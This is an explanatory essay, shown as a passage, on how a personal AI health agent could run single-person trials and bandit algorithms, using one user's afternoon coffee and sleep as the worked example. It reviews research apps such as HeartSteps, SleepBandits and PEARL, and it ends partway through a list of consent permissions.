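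Brown and colleagues' tool compares readings before and after each event. Deliberate rest, for example, was associated with a fall of about 10 to 14 points in the stress score from Garmin watches. But people are more likely to rest when they are stressed, so part of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Regression to the mean can also make harmless things look harmful. In the TummyTrials study, one man's score for irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) worsened by 223 points, on a scale where a change of more than 50 counts as clinically significant. He said the study had not caused the change, because he had begun it just after ten unusually good days.

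Few people allow for other influences unprompted when they test a change on themselves. Daskalova, Kyi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-E*, asked 16 adults how they would run an experiment on themselves. Fifteen said they would make a change for two weeks to a month and then look back to see whether they felt better. Only three mentioned other influences, such as weekends, and tried to allow for them.

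### Running a single-person trial

In a single-person trial, also called an N-of-1 trial, a random draw decides which days Mara has coffee, so her circumstances no longer affect the choice. Busy days are then about as likely to be days with coffee as days without it, and the same is true of every influence that nobody thought to record. Medicine already has a literature on the method. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) cites a user's guide that Kravitz, Duan and colleagues wrote for a US health agency in 2014.

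The agent first forms a hypothesis, and a log is good enough for that. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) sensibly proposes using a large model to suggest what might help a person, and a single-person trial to check the suggestion when uncertainty is high. Mara's hypothesis is that she sleeps longer on workdays without coffee after noon than on workdays when she has her usual cup at half past three. Decaf would make a cleaner comparison, because she would still have her coffee break but with much less caffeine. A colleague could pour either regular coffee or decaf from an unmarked flask, so that Mara didn't know which she was drinking. But Mara hates decaf and will have water instead, so the trial will test the overall effect of skipping afternoon coffee, including the effect of her expectations.

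Next, the agent groups her workdays into blocks of two and randomly picks the day in each block when she has the coffee. It gives her the day's instruction each morning. Blocks spread both conditions evenly over the trial, so a hard month or a change of season affects them about equally. Karkar and colleagues ordered their participants' days completely at random, and some people got the same condition three or four days in a row, or got one condition mostly on weekends. With blocks of two, the same condition can't occur more than two days in a row. However, Mara can work out the second day of each block from the first, and might plan around it.

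Carry-over is an effect of one day's condition on the next day's result. Adults typically clear half of the caffeine they drink in about five hours, so very little is left after a day. Short sleep is more likely to cause carry-over, because a bad night may make Mara sleep longer the following night. In blocks of two, nights without coffee follow a coffee night about three times in four, compared with about one in four for coffee nights. If each coffee night added ten minutes of sleep to the next night, the trial would overstate the sleep lost to coffee by about five minutes (ignoring weekends), which is small enough for Mara's agent to accept.

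Slower effects require a washout, a period after each switch whose data are left out of the analysis. Some of Karkar and colleagues' participants, whose symptoms included constipation, said that a food could take as long as three days to affect them. To test such a food, an agent might use six-day phases and discard the first three days of each, losing half the data. Even with a washout, Mara's trial could not show how she would sleep after months without coffee, once her body had adjusted.

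Mara will also break the schedule sometimes, and the agent has to decide in advance what to do about it. Suppose coffee really does cost her 40 minutes. One day in five is dreadful, which costs her another 60, and on dreadful days she drinks coffee whatever the agent says. An as-treated analysis sorts the nights by what she actually drank. All the dreadful days land on the coffee side, and the estimate comes out at 60 minutes. Sorting by instruction instead keeps the dreadful days evenly spread, but the estimate falls to 32 minutes because she drank coffee on a fifth of the days that were supposed to be without it. Dividing 32 by 0.8, the share of those days on which she complied, recovers the true 40. (This correction assumes that the instruction affects her sleep only through the coffee.)

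Finally, the agent should fix the number of nights before the trial starts and test the results only once, at the end. If it instead tests them at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% will give a false alarm about 14% of the time. Mara can still quit whenever she likes, and a breach of her alertness limit still ends the trial. She is more likely to quit because of boredom than harm. A few participants in Karkar and colleagues' study lost motivation once they felt sure that the food made no difference, and suggested stopping early in such cases.

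### How many nights it takes

If each arm of the trial (with coffee and without) has $n$ nights and her sleep has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A common standard asks for a false alarm in no more than 5% of trials where there is no effect, which gives the 1.96 below, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which gives the 0.84. A trial meets both if the true effect $\delta$ is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

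$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With Mara's standard deviation of 60 minutes, the formula gives these figures.

| True effect of skipping coffee | Nights per arm | Length of trial, workdays only |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 28 | 11 weeks |
| 30 minutes | 63 | 25 weeks |
| 20 minutes | 142 | 57 weeks |
| 15 minutes | 251 | about 2 years |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many nights, so the smallest gain Mara cares about, 15 minutes, would take about two years to detect reliably. That is far too long for a decision about coffee. The agent could shorten the test by accounting for some of the ordinary variation, for example by recording her workload and the day of the week. If this reduced the standard deviation $\sigma$ from 60 minutes to 45, the test would need 44% fewer nights. Mara could also accept a weaker standard of proof. The 5% limit is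 a research convention, and she might reasonably act on odds of three to one when deciding about her own afternoons.

Mara agrees to 18 nights per arm, or 36 in all. That takes just over seven weeks, so she and the agent postpone the review before they start. She sticks to the schedule throughout, which makes her an unusually good subject. She averages 395 minutes on coffee nights and 435 on the others, a difference of 40 minutes.

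The standard error is 60 × √(2/18), or 20 minutes, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 minute to 79 minutes. The agent could check this with a randomisation test, which requires fewer assumptions about how her sleep varies. The test swaps the labels "coffee" and "no coffee" within blocks in all 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible ways and counts how often the relabelled data give a difference of at least 40 minutes in either direction. If coffee had no effect, each relabelling would have been as likely as the real one, so a low count is evidence that coffee had an effect.

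This result is only just statistically significant, which is a reason to suspect that it overstates the effect. If the true effect were 30 minutes, a trial of this size would detect it only about 32% of the time. An estimate has to exceed 39 minutes to be significant, so every trial that found a significant benefit would overstate the 30-minute effect. An agent that ran many short trials and acted only on the significant results would fill its user model with inflated estimates.

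### Pooling with other people's results

One remedy is to combine Mara's result with what the agent knows about other people. Suppose that skipping afternoon coffee adds 10 minutes on average for people like her, and that the true effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15. Write $y$ for her own estimate, $s$ for its standard error, $m$ for the average effect in other people and $\tau$ for the spread between them. If both are roughly normal, the best combined estimate is

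$$\hat{\theta} = w\,y + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $w = 225/(225+400) = 0.36$. Mara's own data get 36% of the weight and other people's results get 64%, so the estimate is 0.36 × 40 + 0.64 × 10, or about 21 minutes. Its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{w}$, or 12 minutes. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this movement towards the average. Mara's data would get more weight if they were more precise or if the effect varied more from person to person. With 72 nights per arm, her standard error would be 10 minutes and her data would get 69% of the weight.

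Based on her own data alone, taken at face value, the chance that skipping coffee gains her more than 15 minutes is about 89%. Pooling lowers it to about 69%, so she should be less confident about her decision.

The spread $\tau$ is easy to overestimate. If a hundred people each ran a trial like Mara's and their true effects had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, their estimates would have a standard deviation of 25 minutes, because each estimate also has a standard error of 20 (15² + 20² = 25²). An agent that used 25 for $\tau$ would trust each trial too much. The average can also be wrong if the people in the pool drank weaker coffee or joined because they already slept badly.

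Shrinkage can also make estimates less accurate for unusual people. Suppose Mara clears caffeine very slowly and coffee really shortens her sleep by an hour. Her trial would give an estimate of 60 minutes on average, but pooling would reduce that to 28. If the agent's assumptions about the population are correct, pooling lowers the expected squared error for anyone whose true effect is within 29 minutes of the average, which is about 95% of people. It raises the expected error for the other 5%, who are often the people with the most to gain from a personal trial.

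The agent can look for signs that she is one of them. Before the trial, it should expect her result to be around 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 25. A difference of 40 minutes would be unremarkable, at 1.2 standard deviations from the expected result. A difference of 90 minutes would be 3.2 standard deviations away, and the agent should then suspect that the pool is a poor match for her and, if she agrees, extend the trial before shrinking her estimate toward the pool's average. Either way, it should keep the unpooled estimate so that she can see how much of the answer came from other people.

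*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* stresses that average effects don't determine how an individual responds, and says one advantage of local trials is that they require little data sharing. Pooling gives up part of that advantage, because other people have to consent to the use of their results. But Mara's trial is so short that her own result has an error of 20 minutes, so the pooled figure is the better guide unless she is one of the exceptions.

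### What happened when people tried it

Researchers have built several apps that guide people through experiments on themselves. *SleepCoacher* (Daskalova, Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues, 2016) used a phone on the bed to record movement and noise, looked for the strongest correlation in each person's data and texted a recommendation based on it. TummyTrials had people with IBS eat a breakfast with or without a suspected food, fast for three hours and then rate their symptoms. *SleepBandits* (Daskalova, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) was a public app that let users choose from 26 sleep experiments. A bandit algorithm, which gradually favours whichever option seems to be working, chose the instructions for each night. Self-E extended the idea beyond sleep, for instance to meditation and energy levels.

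| System | People | Design | Instructions followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepCoacher | 17 students | Two experiments each, in fixed phases of five nights | 53% | Target improved in 22 of 34 experiments |
| TummyTrials | 15 patients | 12 days in random order | 95% | "Strong evidence" for one symptom in one person |
| SleepBandits | 365 app users | Partly random nightly instructions, for as long as the user liked | 60% | 48 people reached a result, none statistically significant |
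| Self-E | 16 adults | Random daily instructions for two weeks | 73% | 12 people found the app useful |

Improvement followed 22 of SleepCoacher's 34 recommendations, but a useless recommendation would also be followed by improvement about half the time. If all 34 were useless, 22 or more would still appear to succeed about 6% of the time. Daskalova and colleagues also found that people who followed the schedule more closely improved more, and that sleep improved in all seven experiments with adherence above 80%. But people may find it easier to keep to a sleep schedule during a calmer month, which could itself improve their sleep. When the researchers applied a stricter test based on effect size, only two of those seven experiments passed, and none of the nine with adherence between 60% and 80% did.

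The design had other weaknesses. Each phase lasted five nights in a fixed order, so exams could easily fall in one phase and a holiday in the next. The first recommendation was a guess from five or six nights of data, with many possible correlations to choose from. The app's final message depended only on which average was better and didn't account for chance.

An earlier pilot of SleepCoacher compared the phone's data with participants' impressions of whether a recommendation had improved their sleep. Participants felt an improvement in 20 of 34 cases, and the data also showed an improvement in 11 of them. They felt no improvement in the other 14, but the data showed an improvement in 8 of them. Impressions and data therefore agreed in 17 of the 34 cases, the rate expected from a coin toss. The data could also be wrong, because the phone could mistake a person lying still for a sleeping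 one.

TummyTrials had the soundest design of the four and the best adherence, with 12 of the 15 patients reporting every day in full. The app tested 49 symptoms across all participants and called a result "strong evidence" if it would come up by chance less than 5% of the time. If none of the foods had mattered, chance alone would have produced about two such results, and there was only one. This doesn't show that the foods were harmless, because Karkar and colleagues had asked people not to test foods they already knew to be triggers, and six days per condition can reliably detect only an effect at least 1.6 times or so the normal daily variation. For Mara's sleep, that would be about 97 minutes. Many participants nevertheless took "no evidence" as proof that the food was safe for them.

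Longer trials would help only if people finished them. SleepBandits tested this by showing some users a result after at least four nights and others after at least ten. In the four-night group 17% reached a result, compared with 7% in the ten-night group, and only about 14% of either group tracked their sleep for ten nights. Of the 48 people who reached a result, 28 slept better with the intervention, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 16% of the time. An earlier system, QuantifyMe, required a strict six-week schedule, and one of its 13 participants completed an experiment.

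Some people also refuse one of the two conditions being compared. A Self-E user testing the effect of sugar was told to eat cookies and said to the researchers, "I'm not going to intentionally do something bad for me." That is reasonable, but it leaves the app with little to compare. The average Self-E user followed 73% of instructions. If the lapses were random, the real difference between the two conditions would shrink to 46% of what the schedule intended (0.73 − 0.27), and an analysis that compares days by the instruction given would need nearly five times as many days as with full compliance. At SleepBandits' 60%, it would need 25 times as many.

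This explains why both apps used as-treated analysis, even though that method reintroduces confounding. The SleepBandits paper suggests showing users both versions so they can see how much their lapses may have distorted the result.

A personal agent could avoid some of these failures. Mara's watch measures her sleep without a phone on the mattress, and her agent can pause the schedule when she travels, much like the planned gap days that Karkar and colleagues propose. It can also test only questions where the plausible effect is large enough to detect. Pooling would make use of short or unfinished trials that these apps could only report as inconclusive. But none of the four studies compared people who ran self-experiments with people who didn't, so we can't tell from them whether self-experiments leave anyone better off.

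### Decisions that no trial can settle

Mara's coffee is close to an ideal case because she makes the choice every day, its effect shows up the same night, and it wears off by the next. Many of the decisions people most want help with lack at least one of these features. She can't alternate between taking and turning down a job in another city, and the same is true of having surgery or telling a friend a painful truth. She can save for retirement every month, but the result arrives decades later. Study methods are also hard to test because their effects last. If a method worked last week, she knows more this week, and a washout period won't undo that.

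The agent can sometimes find a part of the decision that can be tested. Mara could try the commute on a few mornings, or rent in the new city before she sells her flat. For slow outcomes, the agent could measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. This works only as far as the early measure predicts the outcome, which the agent has to learn from research on other people.

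The agent could also look at what happened to other people who faced a similar choice, but pooling their data helps less here than it did for the coffee. People who accepted such an offer may already have been more ambitious, or unhappier where they were, than those who declined. More data of this kind would still have the same flaw as Mara's original log. Randomised studies of other people are much better evidence, if any exist, though they still give an average.

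The agent can always make forecasts and check them. Before Mara decides about the job, it can record an 80% chance that the commute will take less than 45 minutes, and a 60% chance that she will still want to be there in a year. One such forecast is almost useless as a test. But if the agent gives 80% to twenty separate predictions over a couple of years, about 16 should come true. If the 80% figure were accurate, 12 or fewer would come true only about 3% of the time, so after a result that low the agent should lower its confidence in similar predictions. It can also record Mara's own forecasts, which may show that she regularly overestimates how much she will mind a change. If she takes the job, neither set of forecasts will show how the year would have gone had she stayed.

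## Adjusting the advice while still learning

Suppose Mara decides that about 20 minutes of extra sleep is worth giving up the coffee, and asks her agent to remind her to skip it. To test which time works better, the agent sends the reminder at 11:30 on ten workdays and at 13:00 on ten others, in random order. Mara skips the coffee on 8 of the 10 days with the 11:30 reminder and on 4 of the 10 with the 13:00 reminder.

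This test is only a third complete by the usual standard of proof. It needs about 30 workdays of each reminder if the true success rates are 75% and 42%, so another 40 workdays remain. The agent would send the reminder that looks worse on half of those days, and Mara would skip about seven fewer coffees than if it always sent the one that looks better.

If the agent switched to 11:30 for good, it would probably save her those seven, but it would learn nothing more about 13:00. Ten days is a small sample. A reminder that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing on six or more days out of ten, and an agent that drops it after such a run never learns that it usually works. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn about it, even though another currently looks better. The agent has to decide how much to explore, given that Mara bears the consequences when the option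 it tries turns out worse.

(The reward here is a skipped coffee, which is behaviour and not an outcome. That is tolerable in this case because Mara has already made her decision using the sleep data, and the agent varies only the time of the reminder, never the wording.)

### Thompson sampling with two reminders

A bandit algorithm, like the one in SleepBandits, makes this trade-off automatically. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe Thompson sampling as the most common kind in trials of digital health interventions. It keeps a belief about each option, in the statistical sense of a probability distribution over its possible success rates. With a uniform prior, Mara's agent starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its belief is

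$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+f), \qquad \text{with mean}\ \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

This gives the 11:30 reminder a Beta(9,3) distribution, with a mean of 75%, and the 13:00 reminder a Beta(5,7) distribution, with a mean of 42%. Each workday, the agent then follows these steps:

1. It draws one success rate at random from each belief.
2. It sends the reminder with the higher draw.
3. It records whether Mara skipped the coffee.
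4. It adds that success or failure to its belief about the reminder it sent.

The two beliefs overlap a little, so the 13:00 reminder gets the higher draw about 4% of the time. If the agent sends it and Mara skips her coffee, the belief about that reminder becomes Beta(6,7) and the chance of sending it again rises to 6%. If she drinks the coffee, the chance falls to 2.6%. The agent therefore tries each reminder about as often as that reminder is likely to be the better one, given its current beliefs.

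A builder can also set a floor of, say, 10% on the probability of either reminder. The table compares three rules over the next 100 workdays. It assumes that the true rates are 75% and 42% and that Thompson sampling stays at its current 4%.

| Rule | Days with the 13:00 reminder | Skipped coffees lost | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 16.7 | 9 points |
| 10% floor | 10 | 3.3 | 16 points |
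| Thompson sampling | 4 | 1.3 | 25 points |

Mara drinks two more coffees with the floor than with plain Thompson sampling, but the data are much better. An analyst can correct for uneven choices by weighting each day by one divided by the probability of that day's choice. With a 10% floor, a day with the 13:00 reminder counts ten times. If Thompson sampling let the probability fall to 1%, it would count a hundred times, and one lucky afternoon could decide the result.

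Even so, a permanent floor is hard to justify unless Mara's circumstances might change or someone will use the data for another decision. Under the agent's current beliefs, the 13:00 reminder is unlikely to be better, and would probably be only slightly better if it were. Knowing for certain which reminder is better would therefore gain her only about 0.3 skipped coffees per 100 days, while the floor loses her ten times as many.

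### Taking the circumstances into account

The best time for a reminder may depend on the day. When Mara has meetings all morning, she might not see an 11:30 message until after lunch. A contextual bandit estimates how well each option works in the current circumstances. Keeping a separate estimate for every combination of circumstances would leave little data for each one, since three yes-or-no features already make eight combinations. Most systems therefore add up the contributions of individual features.

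HeartSteps, a research app that suggests short bursts of physical activity, works this way. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, give its model of the reward as

$$R_t = g(S_t)^\top \alpha + A_t\, f(S_t)^\top \beta + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the context at time $t$, and $A_t$ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The term with $\alpha$ predicts how much the person would walk anyway, the term with $\beta$ is the advantage of sending a suggestion, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Every night the algorithm updates its belief about $\beta$, which has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It then sends a suggestion with probability

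$$\pi_t = h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu^\top f(S_t) - \eta}{\sqrt{f(S_t)^\top \Sigma\, f(S_t)}}\right)\right)$$

The fraction expresses the expected advantage in standard deviations, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it into a probability. The threshold $\eta$ allows for the harm that a message today may do to later ones. The function $h$ keeps the result between 0.2 and 0.8. If the expected advantage equals its standard deviation and the threshold is zero, the probability is 84%, which $h$ reduces to 80%. A threshold of half a standard deviation would lower the probability to 69%.

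### Randomising at every decision point

A bandit needs starting beliefs, and it chooses some options more often than others, which makes its records hard to analyse. A micro-randomised trial avoids both problems. At each of many moments, the system randomly sends a prompt or doesn't, with a probability that doesn't depend on how well earlier prompts worked. The researchers then compare what people did with and without a prompt. In Mara's case, a micro-randomised trial would test whether a reminder at a given moment gets her to skip coffee, whereas a single-person trial would test how coffee affects her sleep.

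*Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* reports a trial that gave people in cardiac rehabilitation a 25% chance of a text at each of four times a day they had picked. The main outcome was their step count over the next hour. A HeartSteps trial called ADAPT, also in cardiac rehabilitation, randomises activity suggestions twice a day with a probability of 50%, or about 180 times per person over about three months. According to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), researchers will use the data to set the starting beliefs of a learning algorithm in a later trial. A personal agent could also begin by randomising its suggestions evenly for a few weeks before it starts to favour any of them.

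With enough decision points, researchers can also see where and when prompts work, for instance on weekdays or only in the first month. But people won't tolerate a prompt at every opportunity. In two earlier HeartSteps trials, a separate component prompted people to stand up and move. Every five minutes for 12 hours a day, it could send a message if the person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. The researchers wanted an average of 1.5 messages a day, or 0.5 in each four-hour block. If they knew that a person would be sedentary at 20 of the five-minute checks in a block, they could send a message at each of those with a probability of 0.5/20, or 2.5%. They couldn't know the number in advance, so an algorithm adjusted the probability as the block went on.

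*Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) checked how this worked for 82 people. The app sent 10,137 messages at 166,742 eligible moments. On average the algorithm kept to its budget and spread the messages evenly, but not for every participant. The analysis was harder than it needed to be because the system had stored only whether a person was available, not each of the four possible reasons why they weren't.

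### Learning algorithms in use

HeartSteps ran its bandit separately for each of 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure. Each person spent a week wearing a Fitbit and then a week receiving suggestions at a fixed probability of 25%. After that, the algorithm chose five times a day whether to send a suggestion, and its reward was the logarithm of the person's steps in the next half hour. This produced several hundred decisions per person over three months, about as much data as a personal agent could realistically collect.

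Oralytics had less data on each person, so it pooled everyone's. It prompts people to brush their teeth well, and a sensor in the toothbrush measures the result. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, 72 of whom had usable data. For 70 days the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt, and every Sunday it updated a single model using everyone's data. Two people with the same recent brushing and app use had the same probability of getting a prompt at the same time of day, even if they had responded differently to earlier prompts. Everyone in this phase had the same algorithm, so the phase couldn't show whether the learning improved anyone's brushing. The team planned a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

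LowSalt4Life 2, a sodium-reduction trial for people with high blood pressure, shows how slowly evidence can arrive. One group has only the app, and another also has an 80% chance of getting a notification on each visit to a restaurant or grocery shop. After two months, half of the notification group moves to a version that uses Thompson sampling to decide when to send notifications. Gonzalez and colleagues expected two to four visits a week, so a typical person would have made 17 to 35 visits by the first update, only about three to seven of them without a notification. Their model therefore combines estimates for the whole group with estimates for each person. It updates only twice, at two and four months, partly because of the computing required. As of November 2025, the analysis of whether the algorithm's reward was a good one was still to come.

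HealthGuru comes closest to Mara's case. Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, built it as a sleep chatbot whose bandit recommends activities such as yoga or a walk, using the following sleep score as its reward. It uses a rule called LinUCB, which picks the activity $a$ with the largest value of

$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top \mathbf{A}_a^{-1} x}$$

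The first term is the activity's predicted reward in context $x$, and the second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when there is little data on that activity in similar conditions. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of that bonus.

Sixteen people took part for eight weeks. After 16 days of observation, they used HealthGuru for 20 days and an ordinary health chatbot for another 20, in an order that varied between people. They slept 22 minutes longer per night with HealthGuru (6.84 hours versus 6.48) and said they followed 48% of its recommendations, compared with 37% for the other chatbot. The sleep score, which the bandit was designed to raise, did not change significantly.

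This is weak evidence for the bandit. The ordinary chatbot also lacked HealthGuru's motivational techniques, so the extra sleep could have come from those. Wang and colleagues tested eight measures and found significant differences in two, sleep duration and activity score. They report the same test statistic and p-value for both, which may be a copying error. The bandit also had little data to learn from. Participants used HealthGuru on 39% of days, or about eight days each, while the model had to weigh 16 possible context values for every activity.

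### Trials against fixed or random advice

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest finished comparison, a trial in Google's Fitbit app called PEARL. The researchers enrolled 13,463 people who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and assigned them at random to four groups. One group received no extra messages. The other three received one a day, on one of six themes, in the morning or the afternoon. For the random group, the system picked the theme and time at random. For the fixed group, it picked them with probabilities set by a survey at the start, so people heard most about the barriers they had reported. For the fourth group, a contextual bandit picked from the 12 combinations of theme and time, and learned each week from the whole group's step counts.

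| Extra daily steps with the bandit | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no messages | 296 | 210 |
| Compared with random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Compared with fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

In the first month the bandit did better than all three alternatives. But the researchers had chosen month 2 as the main test, and by then its leads over random messages and fixed rules were no longer statistically significant (the 95% interval for the lead over fixed rules was about −25 to 295 steps). Its lead over no messages was significant in month 2, but that wasn't one of the four comparisons they had specified for the main analysis.

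So the bandit may well have helped a little. A lead of 135 steps is about 2% of what these people walked before the trial, and achieving it took data from thousands of users. The analysis covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper reports 68%, which doesn't match its counts), because many withdrew, wore the device too little or turned out to be ineligible. The fixed rules were also a weak comparison. They sent many messages about people's physical surroundings, which users liked least, partly because the messages were written as if there were pavements or stairs nearby when there weren't.

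An earlier trial looks much more favourable at first. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group got daily texts chosen by Thompson sampling, another got random texts, and a control group got only a weekly question about mood. Steps rose by 19% with Thompson sampling, 1.6% with random texts and 3.9% in the control group.

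However, the group with the learning algorithm had started lowest. In the fitted model, it rose from 3,197 steps a day to about 3,800, while the random group rose from 3,698 to about 3,760. The two groups ended almost level, and some of the 19% increase may be regression to the mean. The analysis gave each person their own starting level but assumed that everyone in a group shared the same trend, which can make differences in trend look more certain than they are. The algorithm also sent more messages, leaving out the motivational text on 9% of days, compared with 24% for the random group. But the number of messages alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the random group received far more texts than the control group and did no better.

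### Telling personalisation from luck

Even if an algorithm clearly beat random messages, that wouldn't prove it had adapted to individuals. Suppose message A adds 200 steps a day for 70% of people and nothing for the rest, while message B adds 200 only for the other 30%. Choosing at random would add 100 steps a day on average, sending everyone A would add 140, and sending each person the right message would add 200. An algorithm that learned only that A works for more people would therefore beat random choice by 40 steps without personalising anything. To isolate the effect of personalisation, a trial would need a comparison group in which everyone gets the single message that works best on average. Neither PEARL nor Aguilera and colleagues' trial had one.

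PEARL's bandit learned things about the population. It sent more messages about ability than the random group received, and more of them later in the day. The features that influenced it most were baseline steps, weight and age, which don't change much in two months. Relying on them is closer to sorting people into types than to learning from each person's responses. Users rated the bandit's messages as well customised more often (37%) than those from the fixed rules (25%). But 11% of the people who answered in the no-message group gave the same favourable rating, so the question can't have measured customisation alone.

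Patterns in one person's data can also be accidental. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that HeartSteps' forecasts looked strikingly personal for some users. The app seemed to have learned that suggestions always helped one user, and that they helped another only when recent activity had been steady. To test whether such patterns could arise by chance, the researchers simulated each user 500 times as if suggestions had no effect, or as if the feature in question made no difference. They kept the user's real circumstances, reran the algorithm on the simulated step counts and counted how often an equally striking pattern appeared. If it appears often, the original pattern is poor evidence of personalisation.

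Mara's reminders need the same check. If reminders at both times worked on 60% of days, trying each time for ten days would still produce a gap of four or more successes about 11% of the time. Among 91 such people, one time would appear to work better for around ten of them. A bandit algorithm can prolong this mistake because it rarely retries an option that did badly at first by chance.

### How the learning goes wrong

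Most bandits choose the action with the best immediate reward. Suppose a reminder raises Mara's chance of skipping coffee that day by 30 percentage points, minus 5 points for each reminder in the previous five workdays, because she gets used to them. With a reminder every workday, each one still adds 5 points, so the agent keeps sending them and gains 0.25 skipped coffees a week. With three reminders a week, each one adds 15 points on average and the weekly gain is 0.45. The agent can't discover that fewer reminders work better if it considers only one day at a time.

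HeartSteps' threshold $\eta$ is meant to deal with this. It depends on a running dose of recent messages, in which each message loses 5% of its weight at every decision point, and so half its weight in just under three days. In Mara's case, the right threshold is the total effect that one more reminder takes away from later ones. At three reminders a week, this loss is 3 × 5, or 15 points, which equals the gain from a reminder, so the agent would stop there. Oralytics instead includes an estimate of the later effects in the reward. Both corrections depend on an accurate estimate of habituation, which takes long trials to obtain.

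Lee and colleagues attribute PEARL's weaker second month to its reward, which counted only the steps in the 24 hours after each message. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it. In their day-by-day model, the bandit's advantage over no messages shrank by an estimated 0.6 steps per day, but the interval runs from a decline of 3.4 to a rise of 2.2, so the advantage may not have shrunk at all.

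A reward can also become a less accurate measure of success over time. The sodium trial can't measure salt at each meal, so its algorithm counts a notification as successful if the person opens the app within half an hour. Early on, that may be a fair sign of looking up a low-salt dish. Someone who has learned which dishes to order no longer needs the app, so the algorithm will record that success as a failure and send fewer notifications. Gonzalez and colleagues foresaw this and accepted it because people tire of notifications anyway.

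The person's life may also change. If Mara's lunch moves from noon to 13:30, her old data may favour the wrong reminder. At a probability of 4%, the agent would try the 13:00 reminder about once every five weeks, and with a 10% floor, about once every two weeks. The agent could also give older data less weight. If each day counts 2% less than the day after it, the agent in effect uses about 50 days of data, so it can adapt, but its estimates never become more precise than that amount of data allows.

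Some failures are plain software faults. Oralytics lost seven people's data because it saved them incorrectly, and HeartSteps lost nearly eight weeks of step counts because of a server error. Such faults matter more when the software learns from its own records. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes can spread, because each decision affects the data behind later ones. Oralytics had fallback rules. If it couldn't build a new schedule of prompts, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. It also left malformed data out of its updates. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and Yan, 2024) argues for planning, before deployment, how to monitor for such problems, to protect participants and keep the data useful. Mara's agent should at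 least log every option it considered, the probability of each and the version of the rule it used.

### Limits on exploration

Bandit algorithms tend to try options they have little data on. If Mara's agent came up with the option of posting the reminder in her team's group chat, it would start with a uniform belief about that option. A draw from that belief would be higher than a draw from its belief about the 11:30 reminder 25% of the time, even though nothing suggests that a public reminder is a good idea. The limits therefore have to apply before the algorithm chooses, as a list of permitted options. A penalty in the reward would come too late, because the agent would learn of it only after Mara's colleagues had read the message.

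Mara should approve the list and be able to strike off an option for a day without giving a reason. HeartSteps users could set times when they didn't want to be disturbed, and the app sent no suggestions while they seemed to be driving. The HealthGuru chatbot recommended a walk to one participant who was recovering from COVID, and when he mentioned this, it suggested gentle stretching instead. The agent should record such a refusal as a change in what is available, not as evidence that walks don't work.

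Every option on the list should also be reversible. A badly timed reminder affects only one afternoon's coffee. The agent should not experiment with doses of medication or messages to Mara's employer, however promising the average result, because one bad result could do lasting harm.

For options that pass, she can set a budget. If she is willing to lose $B$ skipped coffees per 100 days and the worse reminder is less effective by $\Delta$, the probability of sending it should be at most

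$$\varepsilon = \frac{B}{100\,\Delta}$$

With a budget of two coffees and a gap of one third, this allows 6%. The gap is an estimate, and on the agent's current beliefs it could plausibly be as large as 0.7, which would lower the limit to about 3%. A cautious agent would use the 3% limit until it knew more. The limit controls only the average loss, so it can't replace the rule about reversible options.

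Finally, the exploration needs a stopping rule. Mara and the agent might agree to end it after 100 workdays, or earlier if she skips the coffee on ten or fewer days in any block of 20. Each block has a 1.4% chance of triggering the early stop if her true rate of skipping is still 75%, and an 87% chance if it has fallen to 40%. When the exploration stops, the agent goes back to the 11:30 reminder, or to no reminder if that has stopped working too, and doesn't explore again until Mara agrees.

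## Getting consent to experiments in a person's own life

Mara let a random draw decide when she drank her coffee, and later let the agent vary the time of its reminders. Neither followed from her earlier decision to connect her watch. An agent that learns from outcomes needs four separate permissions:

1. To record outcomes. The agent stores how long Mara slept and whether she had coffee.
2. To personalise from them. It uses that record to change what it advises her.
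3. To vary its advice in order to learn. It sometimes gives advice other than its best guess.
4. To use her results for other people. It pools them with other users' data or trains a shared model on them.

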